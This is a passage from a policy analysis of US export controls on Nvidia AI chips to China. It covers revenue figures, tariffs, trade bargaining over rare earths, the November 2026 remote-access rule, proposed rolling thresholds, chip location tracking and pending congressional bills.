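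Large volumes matter more for training. If H200s help DeepSeek build a better model, the Chinese military can use that model without having any H200s itself, and checks on who uses the chips would not prevent this. This is a stronger reason to limit sales than the risk of diverted hardware, though it applies to anything that improves Chinese AI. Beijing's rationing also reduces the military risk less than the fall in volume suggests, because officials chose to give the scarce H200s to leading AI developers for training, the use from which the military could gain most indirectly.

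## Sales as a source of revenue and as a bargaining concession

Chip sales to China also earn money, part of it for the US government, and Washington has used permission to sell in its negotiations with Beijing. The Chinese government has to let the chips in for sales to earn revenue, and it has to want them for the permission to be useful in bargaining.

### What Nvidia earns from China

Nvidia now reports revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. On that basis, Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, puts revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong at $25.0 billion for the year to January 2025. The company originally reported $17.1 billion for that year, based on customers' billing addresses. Two later filings, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Nvidia (2026), continue the series by quarter.

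| Period | Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.0 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8% |

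These figures do not measure how many AI chips went to China, because customers based there may ship Nvidia's products elsewhere and the totals include gaming and workstation cards. In the quarter to July 2026, Hopper chips shipped to China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia does not break down the other $7 billion from Chinese customers, but most of its Chinese revenue evidently did not depend on the H200 licences.

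Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was 2.1% of the $115.8 billion in revenue reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Over the first nine months of the fiscal year, licensed sales were at most $3.3 billion out of $294 billion in revenue, or about 1%.

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. It beat the forecast by $7.8 billion, and licensed Hopper sales to China account for less than a third of that. For the following quarter it forecast $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, again without licensed Hopper sales, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, which is more than the Hopper business Nvidia gave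 up.

In August 2025 Huang said China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year "if we were able to address it with competitive products" (Fortune, 2025). This figure is believable because the H200s that Chinese companies asked for in December 2025 were worth over $54 billion. The American cap would have allowed about $23 billion of that, and Beijing's reported limit at most $5.4 billion. Huang was probably right about what Chinese companies were willing to spend, but his estimate is of little use for predicting sales because those companies do not decide how many chips they can buy.

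### The government's share

The US government wanted 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Kress told investors in August 2025 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of this payment but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. It would have raised only about $9 million, based on the roughly $60 million of H20 revenue under the new licences that Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports.

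The Constitution is an obstacle to any such payment because it provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", which the Supreme Court reads strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports as a tax rather than a fee for a service, because it rose with the value of the cargo and not with the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of export revenue also rises with the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately bars fees for licence applications. Washington could have called the payment voluntary, but a payment that a company makes because it needs a licence is hardly voluntary.

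The 25% charge on the H200 is instead a tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States for testing, and the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A critic could argue that the tariff is in substance an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. But Nvidia, which pays the tariff and would have the clearest right to sue, has little reason to challenge the arrangement that got it the licences.

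A 25% tariff on the full $2.4 billion would come to $600 million, roughly an hour's revenue for a federal government that takes in more than $5 trillion a year. There is no public figure for what the government received. It could be lower than $600 million, because the tariff applies to the value declared at customs, which may be less than the price the Chinese customer pays, and because any H20s in the total may have followed other rules. It could also be higher, because the tariff would have applied to H200s that came through the United States and then went unsold. If the whole Hong Kong stock took that route, receipts could be several times $600 million.

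Nvidia reports that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so the money has come out of its own profits, although supporters sometimes describe such a charge as money from China.

### Who loses when Beijing refuses

Nvidia has to commit money long before it knows whether Beijing will allow a chip into China, and a Chinese official can refuse the finished product in a day. According to Nvidia's annual report, manufacturing can take more than twelve months, and the company sometimes places orders it cannot cancel, pays premiums or leaves deposits to secure supply.

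The H20 shows how expensive losing a market can be, although Washington, not Beijing, closed it. The licence requirement of April 2025 left Nvidia with chips and purchase commitments it could not use. The company recorded a loss of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. It later sold some of the stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Nvidia recorded a loss of only $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of the 2027 fiscal year. This was probably smaller than the H20 loss because Nvidia designed the H20 for China, where customers could not buy anything better, whereas companies elsewhere also use the H200. More losses may follow if Nvidia owns the chips in Hong Kong. At the company's average costs, about a quarter of the sale price, 600,000 H200s would have cost around $4 billion to make, and they lose value as newer chips arrive.

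Prepayment moves this risk to the customer. Under the terms Nvidia introduced in January 2026, a Chinese company that had paid in full would have its money tied up if customs stopped the delivery. Suppliers also bear some of the risk, since Nvidia can ask them to pause production, as it did with the H20. The US government bears almost none, because the tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, before Beijing decides whether to admit it.

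New H200s also use factory capacity that could make other chips. After a 25% tariff, an H200 sold for $27,000 leaves Nvidia $20,250. The chip has one processor die and 141 gigabytes of memory, so Nvidia receives $20,250 per die, or about $144 per gigabyte. A B300 sells for roughly $40,000 and has two dies and 288 gigabytes, so Nvidia receives about $20,000 per die, or $139 per gigabyte. Nvidia therefore earns about the same from scarce capacity either way, but an agency in Beijing can block the Chinese sale by withholding approval.

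Revenue was a reasonable argument for selling the H200s Nvidia had in stock when Trump announced the sales, because the manufacturing capacity for those chips had already been used. It was a much weaker argument for making more.

Kress has argued that Nvidia could replace even larger losses of Chinese revenue. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many customers were waiting for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an obvious interest in reassuring investors a week after Huang's departure. But if she is right, selling to China mostly changes who gets Nvidia's chips and adds little to the company's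 revenue.

### Does Chinese revenue pay for American research?

Supporters of exports also argue that Chinese sales fund the research that keeps American chips ahead. At Nvidia's average production cost, $2.4 billion of sales would leave $1.8 billion, or $1.2 billion after the full tariff. That is about a sixth of the $7.1 billion the company spent on research and development in the quarter to July 2026. The money would be useful if Nvidia were short of funds, but it is not.

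Nvidia's research spending has not depended on sales to China. Its Hopper shipments to China fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to zero in the same quarter a year later, while its research spending rose from $4.0 billion to $6.3 billion. In the first half of the 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and nearly $40 billion on buying back its shares, so an additional billion dollars from China would more likely have gone to shareholders than to research.

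A better version of the argument is that a company has more reason to develop a chip if it can sell it in more countries. Sales to China of $50 billion a year would add about 11% to Nvidia's revenue at its October 2026 rate. But the H200 was already designed, so selling it rewards past work. Sales would encourage new research only if Nvidia expected both governments to let it sell future chips in China, and nothing since 2022 gives it much reason to expect that.

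### When permission to buy is worth something

Washington could accept all this and still sell chips to China in return for something else. A concession, in bargaining, is something a government gives up because the other side values it and will pay for it. Permission to buy is a peculiar concession because the other side can ignore it. If $V$ is what Beijing gains from importing the chips, after subtracting the risks of dependence and the harm to Chinese chipmakers, the permission is worth

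$$\max(0,\,V).$$

In the earlier worked example, training brought a benefit of 20 and inference 10, against a bar of 16 when the chance of a cut-off was 30%. Permission to import chips for training is then worth 4 to Beijing, and permission for inference is worth nothing. Beijing would therefore offer concessions worth at most 4, although an American negotiator who saw how badly Chinese companies wanted the chips might expect concessions worth the full benefit of 30.

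If the United States licenses more chips than Beijing will let in, the extra licences don't get China any more chips, so threatening to withdraw them puts little pressure on Beijing.

American permission to buy chips could still matter to Beijing as a precedent. A government that has allowed sales of the H200 will find it harder to explain why the next chip is too dangerous, and one that trades export controls for other favours shows that the controls are negotiable. Permission also gives Beijing a fallback in a shortage, such as the one that led it to offer limited purchases in July 2026. Chinese technology companies want the chips, so American licences also allow Chinese officials to reward them with import permits.

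Washington has weakened its bargaining position by promoting the sales as good for America. If a sale makes Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, as Lutnick hoped, Beijing can reasonably ask why it should make concessions to get the chips.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Memory would help Huawei build more of its own chips, so for Beijing it has none of the H200's drawbacks. For the United States, relaxing those controls would be a far bigger concession than allowing H200 sales.

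### Chips in the trade talks

Chip licences were most clearly linked to Chinese concessions in the summer of 2025. That April, in response to Trump's tariffs, Beijing had begun requiring export licences for seven rare earths (metals used in electronics and strong magnets) and for magnets containing them. After the London talks in June, China agreed to speed up these exports, and in July Washington let H20 sales resume. Lutnick said the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets, and Bessent's remark about a "negotiating chip" suggested the same.

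Two American cabinet members described the H20 approval as part of an exchange, but China's Commerce Ministry said Washington had approved the chip on its own initiative. The deal also covered chip-design software and aircraft parts, which China wanted too. It is impossible to tell how much the H20 contributed to the deal. Within weeks Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, which suggests that it had not conceded much to get the chip.

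Washington and Beijing reached their next bargain without a US concession on AI chips. In late September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing answered on 9 October with much broader rare-earth controls. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year, and Washington also cut tariffs. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell.

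Washington began to consider H200 sales the following month, and accounts of how this came about differ. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*, drawing on Reuters, connects the review with the warmer relations that followed the truce. A later Reuters report, cited in Mediafax's *Nvidia oprește livrările cipurilor de AI către China*, calls the licences a special arrangement Washington and Beijing negotiated after the summit. TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, credits Huang and Trump. Trump announced that he had "informed" Xi, who had responded positively, but named nothing China would do in return.

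The events that followed fit Trump's version best. China turned the chips away at customs five weeks later, which a government does not usually do with something it has negotiated for. Beijing may have wanted the precedent without the chips, or Washington may have offered the H200 to preserve good relations. Either would make the offer a concession of a sort, but there is no documented evidence that China gave anything in return.

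| Period | American step on chips | Chinese step | Evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Speeds up exports of rare earths and magnets | American officials describe one; Beijing does not |
| October to December 2025 | Considers, then announces, H200 sales | Suspends its October rare-earth controls | Mostly timing; China's suspension matched the American one on affiliates |
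| May to August 2026 | Licenses about ten firms, then others | Admits the first sizeable deliveries | Timing only |
| September to early November 2026 | Keeps the licences in place | Continues approving purchases one by one | None known |
| Mid-November 2026 | Restricts remote access | Promises countermeasures | Retaliation rather than exchange |

The 2026 summits do not strengthen the case. When Trump and Xi met in May, no licensed H200 had yet been delivered. Beijing offered to allow limited purchases about two months later. The meeting may have contributed, but the shortage of training chips explains the offer at least as well. After the September summit, hundreds of thousands of H200s were still in Hong Kong. If either leader asked for movement on the chips, the request had no visible effect on the volume.

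### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China's rare-earth controls have worked better as a bargaining tool than American chip licences. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes most of its strong magnets, which go into products such as car motors and missiles. Manufacturers need new magnets for every unit they build, so a halt in supply hurts them within weeks. Ford shut a Chicago car plant for about a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. H200 chips already sold to China, by contrast, keep running for years after Washington blocks new sales.

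Washington also wants American companies to have the magnets, so Beijing can use the threat of withholding them as leverage. Washington cannot do the same with H200s while Beijing is turning the chips away.

China's October 2025 export controls would have required a licence even for some products made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing would have reviewed applications connected with advanced chips case by case, much as American rules later required for the H200. If Beijing had enforced the controls, it could have slowed production of the chips that Washington was deciding whether to sell.

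Using this power also has a drawback for China, because it gives the United States a reason to develop its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Washington is responding to a possible cut-off much as Beijing does, by paying more for a domestic supplier. But new mines, refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and until they are running, China can harm American manufacturers quickly.

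This limits what Washington can do with chip controls. When it tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. American negotiators had to consider that these might include rare earths, while the H200 licences gave them little to offer in return.

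## What influence over Chinese demand the exporter keeps

Washington and Nvidia can always reduce the number of American chips that China buys, by refusing a licence or declining to ship. Getting China to buy more is much harder. As long as Beijing admits fewer chips than Chinese companies have ordered, purchases rise only if officials there admit more. Washington and Nvidia therefore have to make imports more attractive to those officials, or make going without them more damaging to China.

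| Lever | Can it reduce purchases? | Can it raise them while Beijing rations imports? |
|---|---|---|
| A better chip | Yes, if Washington withholds it | Sometimes |
| Price | Yes, if Nvidia raises it | Hardly, since companies already want more at the official price |
| Allocation of supply | Yes | No |
| Software support | Slowly, if Nvidia withholds updates | Hardly |
| Controls on chipmaking tools and HBM | No | Possibly, by prolonging the shortage |
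| Action against smuggling | Yes, for smuggled chips | Possibly, by removing a substitute |
| Limits on remote access | Yes, for rented compute | Possibly, but they also add to the fear of a cut-off |

### How much Chinese companies still want the chips

By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards. The Indian Express reports that the cards cost about $11,400 each, or more than $35 billion in total, and that the companies wanted them mainly for inference. A month later all Chinese orders came to about $70 billion, according to the Bloomberg report that Stockton cites. At that price, this would be about six million cards. Bloomberg expected 700,000 to arrive by the end of 2027, about 11% of the orders and close to the 5% to 10% that Nvidia had told its partners to expect.

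These orders probably overstate what the companies would buy, because buyers expect rationing. If every buyer had asked for ten times what it needed, real demand would be around 600,000 cards, and Nvidia could meet it by the end of 2027. An October filing by Tansun Technology, a financial technology and AI-computing company listed in Shenzhen, is firmer evidence. The company said it had agreed to buy 20,000 cards, which would cost about $228 million at the reported price.

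Unofficial prices also suggest strong demand. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that the price of more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, was only an offer. It also cites a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. Eight cards would cost 3.5 million yuan at that price, so the server offer looks high even after allowing for the rest of the machine. But the university's price is about 2.4 times the $27,000 that Chinese companies were quoted in December 2025, a larger premium than small buyers usually pay.

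### Whether Beijing will admit the RTX Pro 5500

In September 2026 China's industry ministry asked some companies how many 5500s they planned to buy and what they would use them for. It told some of them it intended to approve the purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. No formal approval had become public by early December, although Chinese developers expected several thousand cards by the end of the year.

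Beijing had blocked purchases of similar cards before. In September 2025 it made companies cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. On 15 May 2026 it stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that AI companies were buying because they could not get H200s, The Next Web reports.

The 5500 performs about as well as the 6000D, so Beijing's friendlier response probably had little to do with Nvidia's offer. China's chip shortage had worsened. Beijing also risks little by approving a card that Nvidia can hardly supply, and officials can stop issuing permits if deliveries grow.

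### Offering a better chip

A chip's quality seems to affect Beijing's decisions. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 but approved a first batch of H200s in January 2026. By then Chinese chips rivalled the H20 but lagged far behind the H200, which is roughly six times as fast, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. Reuters took the approval as a sign that Beijing was prioritising its internet companies. But customs officers kept almost all of the H200s out for months.

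This lever also weakens as Chinese chips improve. In the earlier example, the Chinese state admits a chip for training if its benefit over Chinese chips exceeds 16. If a new Huawei chip cuts the H200's benefit from 20 to 15, the state no longer admits the H200 for training, and Washington has to license a better chip to get one admitted.

The obvious next offer is Blackwell, but Trump has repeatedly supported keeping it from China. Washington would have to give up more of its lead in computing power to make the offer, and Beijing could still turn it down.

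### Price, allocation and support

Price matters when companies are free to choose. Tom's Hardware reports that the 6000D cost around $7,000 in China, while smugglers sold the faster RTX 5090 for as little as $3,500. Nvidia could have won some customers by charging less for the 6000D. But companies already want more H200s at the official price than Beijing will let in, so a discount would only add to the unmet demand. It might also make Beijing stricter, because a cheaper H200 would take more business from Huawei's training chips.

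Offering large volumes has not secured Chinese demand either. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s in the summer of 2025, but Beijing then told firms to stop buying, and many of the unfinished chips sat at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia can decide which Chinese company receives its scarce 5500s, but this gives it influence over companies that are already eager to buy, not over Beijing.

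Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance about proposed licensing requirements for the H200, according to congressional disclosures reported in Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether their advice changed the rule. Workable terms can keep a company from walking away, but both companies wanted the chips anyway and lacked Beijing's permission.

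A promise of long software support would make a chip more useful and a cut-off less disruptive. But Nvidia cannot guarantee that support, because the US government could forbid the updates.

### Chipmaking tools and memory

Controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM increase China's need for imported AI chips without limiting those imports. A factory that cannot get enough tools or memory makes fewer chips, so its customers look abroad. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the December 2024 rule created eight new control entries covering memory, equipment and related software, and extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made products.

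These controls probably give Washington its strongest influence over Chinese demand for imported chips. Beijing offered to admit some H200s in July 2026, during a shortage that the controls had helped to cause. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to spend more on its own equipment and memory makers. New suppliers take years to build, so keeping China short of chips can lead to some imports now but fewer later.

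The controls also cost the equipment makers money. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto silicon, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### Action against smuggling

Smuggled chips make it easier for China to refuse licensed ones. Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import* cites a Financial Times report that sellers smuggled at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months from May 2025. Chinese customs officers began stricter checks that autumn, first on the H20 and the 6000D and then on all advanced chips that break American rules, so for a time both governments were trying to keep those chips out of China.

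Enough smuggled chips still get through to support a market. CNA reports that sellers were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in late October 2026. Eight B300s cost roughly $320,000, so a smuggler can lose several shipments for each one that arrives and still make money.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them. If such measures work, more Chinese companies will ask Beijing for permission to buy licensed chips, but Beijing will still be free to refuse.

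### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also avoid both governments' chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this trade. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers the foreign subsidiaries of such companies.

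The threshold is low. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832}\approx 758$$

of them to reach 12 million, or about 95 eight-chip servers. With B300s, which score 54,000 each on 4-bit arithmetic, 223 chips are enough. Meituan says it used 50,000 chips to train LongCat-2.0. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold as a small order without a licence.

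BIS counts chips together if they are in one data centre or in linked centres that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected centres. This would be of little use for training a large model but could work for inference. By the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's rough estimate of 8,000 users per chip, 700 H200s could serve more than five million people a month.

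The rule also applies after a sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs approval. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them, so using an intermediary does not avoid it. If a data centre won't show an exporter how it checks its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt.

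Data centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items on a shopping site, but Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to require a licence for these too after 90 days.

A separate requirement covers all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. American companies' data centres in the five countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tougher licensing.

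It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a lawsuit. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new legislation. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised many companies that had accepted its earlier advice.

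### Would closing the alternatives open the Chinese market?

Limits on remote access to chips could increase licensed sales. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia loses less when Beijing blocks it from buying H200s. If Washington stopped those rentals, blocking purchases would hurt China more, and officials might approve more imports.

The closure also affects how reliable Beijing thinks American supply is. The bar of 16 in the worked example assumes a 0.3 chance of a cut-off. Suppose the loss of rented compute raises the benefit of importing H200s from 15 to 20. Beijing then approves them if its estimate of that chance hasn't risen. If the closure convinces officials that the chance is 0.45, the bar rises to 22 and they still refuse. With these invented numbers, the pressure works only if the estimated chance stays below 0.4.

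The evidence that the exporter can influence Chinese demand is mixed. Beijing offered to admit H200s in July 2026 because companies were short of chips. Two months earlier, it had blocked the gaming card they were using as a substitute, even though they were already short. After H20 sales stopped in April 2025, Chinese companies bought far more from Huawei and its domestic rivals.

It is too early to tell from the November rule how much influence the exporter keeps over Chinese demand, because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s the day after BIS announced it. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but in early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Beijing could respond to the loss of rented compute by admitting whatever 5500s Nvidia can make, and H200s from Hong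 Kong if their owner will deliver them.

Beijing would probably also put more money into Chinese production. A government that treats imports as a stopgap has reason to buy foreign chips while it builds up its own industry. Closing the alternatives is therefore more likely to bring a temporary rise in imports than a lasting market.

### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed a way to keep China dependent without giving it much computing power. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, he objected to defining the export limit by American technology, as in selling China America's "fourth best" chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). An American chip can be several generations old and still be much better than anything China makes.

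Moolenaar wanted to base the limit on China's technology instead, using what he called a rolling technical threshold. The United States would sell only chips marginally better than the best one China could produce in commercial quantities, so the threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess Chinese chips, and BIS would set limits on total processing performance, performance density (processing performance relative to chip size), the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth.

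The second part of the proposal would cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Chinese users could rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same technical threshold, but the companies would log users' jobs and block attempts to train frontier models.

With $U$ for American compute and $C$ for what China has without further imports, the cap allows imports of

$$M=\max(0,\;0.1\,U-C).$$

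The result depends on whether $U$ and $C$ are totals or yearly additions. The letter refers both to the compute a country possesses and to the sum of chips China makes and buys. At the start of 2026 the United States had very roughly 11 million H100-equivalents and China had two million, or 18% of the US total, so a cap on totals would have allowed no imports. The earlier estimates for new compute in 2026 were 23 million for the United States and 1.5 million for China, so a cap on yearly additions would have allowed 800,000 H200s.

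The outcome also depends on estimates of Chinese production. Moolenaar relied on the Commerce Department's forecast for 2025, which looks much too low compared with IDC's later count of shipments.

Moolenaar's proposal is well designed as a limit on sales. It prevents China from making up for weaker chips by buying large numbers of them, and the American lead does not suffer if Beijing refuses to buy. But Moolenaar also expected the sales to prolong Chinese dependence, because he assumed that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative for the foreseeable future. He mentioned Beijing's security concerns about Nvidia but did not consider that Beijing might keep the chips out.

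Beijing has very little reason to admit an American chip that is only marginally better than a Chinese one. In the worked example, Chinese makers lose learning worth 4 when companies import chips, so an American chip worth only 3 more than an equally available Chinese one fails the test even if Beijing sees no risk of a cut-off. The cap also makes supply less secure, because every chip China makes for itself reduces what it may import.

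Shortages make the proposal more workable than this suggests. If Huawei has sold out, buyers must choose between an American chip and none, so even a mediocre one is worth a lot. The orders for the 5500 show that companies will buy such a chip, and the industry ministry's response suggests that Beijing may let them. The rolling threshold could therefore produce some sales while Chinese makers cannot meet demand. Those sales would stop once Chinese makers could, which is when Moolenaar would need Chinese developers to stay.

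### Checking where chips are

Washington could reduce smuggling if it knew where exported chips were. A trusted server can narrow down a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

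On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Checking what a chip is doing is much harder. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter for counting calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Existing counters are easy to reach through a chip's built-in software, so an owner could probably tamper with them.

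A location check could confirm that chips sold to China under licence had stayed at the approved site. BIS would like that confirmation, but Beijing has reason to dislike chips that send signals abroad from its data centres. The Cyberspace Administration had already cited American tracking proposals in its objections to the H20. A chip can report its location without having a remote off switch, but officials who distrust Nvidia may suspect one anyway.

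Washington could require the checks everywhere except in China, where the buyer has already passed a licensing review. That would help against smuggling without tracking chips in Chinese data centres, though Chinese officials might still worry about a function that Nvidia had built in but promised not to use. This concern does not seem decisive, since China's industry ministry signalled approval of the 5500 while Congress was debating tracking.

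### The bills in Congress

Congress was close to limiting chip sales by law in early December 2026. On 12 November Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked for four bills to go into the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that by 4 December congressional leaders and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, had agreed to include three of them. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the administration could lobby for changes.

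| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese remote access | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Seek allied limits on chipmaking tools for China, then apply American controls to foreign suppliers | Cleared for the defence bill |
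| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department authority over remote access | The House has passed it, but it is not among the three |

Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ because lawmakers have revised it. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version a House committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Lau and colleagues describe the updated bill as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Eastland says the ban would start one generation above the H200, so the Commerce Department could apparently keep licensing H200s.

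An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing some of the machines they had already sold to China, but the current version would let them do so with American permission. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the bill would not restrict Nvidia's own sales and that supporters hope it will slow the development of competing Chinese chips.

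The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. Nvidia said in July that the bill could have "a material impact on our business". The AI Overwatch Act's remote access provisions may partly overlap with that bill.

These bills would give Washington more power to limit Chinese purchases but take away its best means of encouraging them. A president could no longer offer Beijing Blackwells in return for a concession unless Congress agreed, which some supporters of the bills would count as an advantage. The bills would also make American policy more predictable, but this would do little to reassure Beijing, because they would keep some chips unavailable without guaranteeing the supply of any others.

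### What Gulf buyers accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted American conditions to get AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to align its security rules with America's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

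Neither country has a domestic maker of advanced AI chips to protect, so their alternatives to American chips are other imports, and Huawei has had few to export. The buyers are also close to their governments. For example, G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so he is unlikely to order chips that another official would block at customs.

Fear of losing access to American chips should matter in the Gulf too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities. But a Gulf government that refuses American chips for that reason has to do without them now, whereas Beijing can send its orders to Huawei instead.

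The comparison is imperfect because Washington offered the Gulf its best chips and China older ones. Beijing might accept more conditions for GB300s than for H200s. But it would probably not promise to phase out Huawei's hardware, as G42 did, because replacing American chips with Huawei's is a central aim of its policy.
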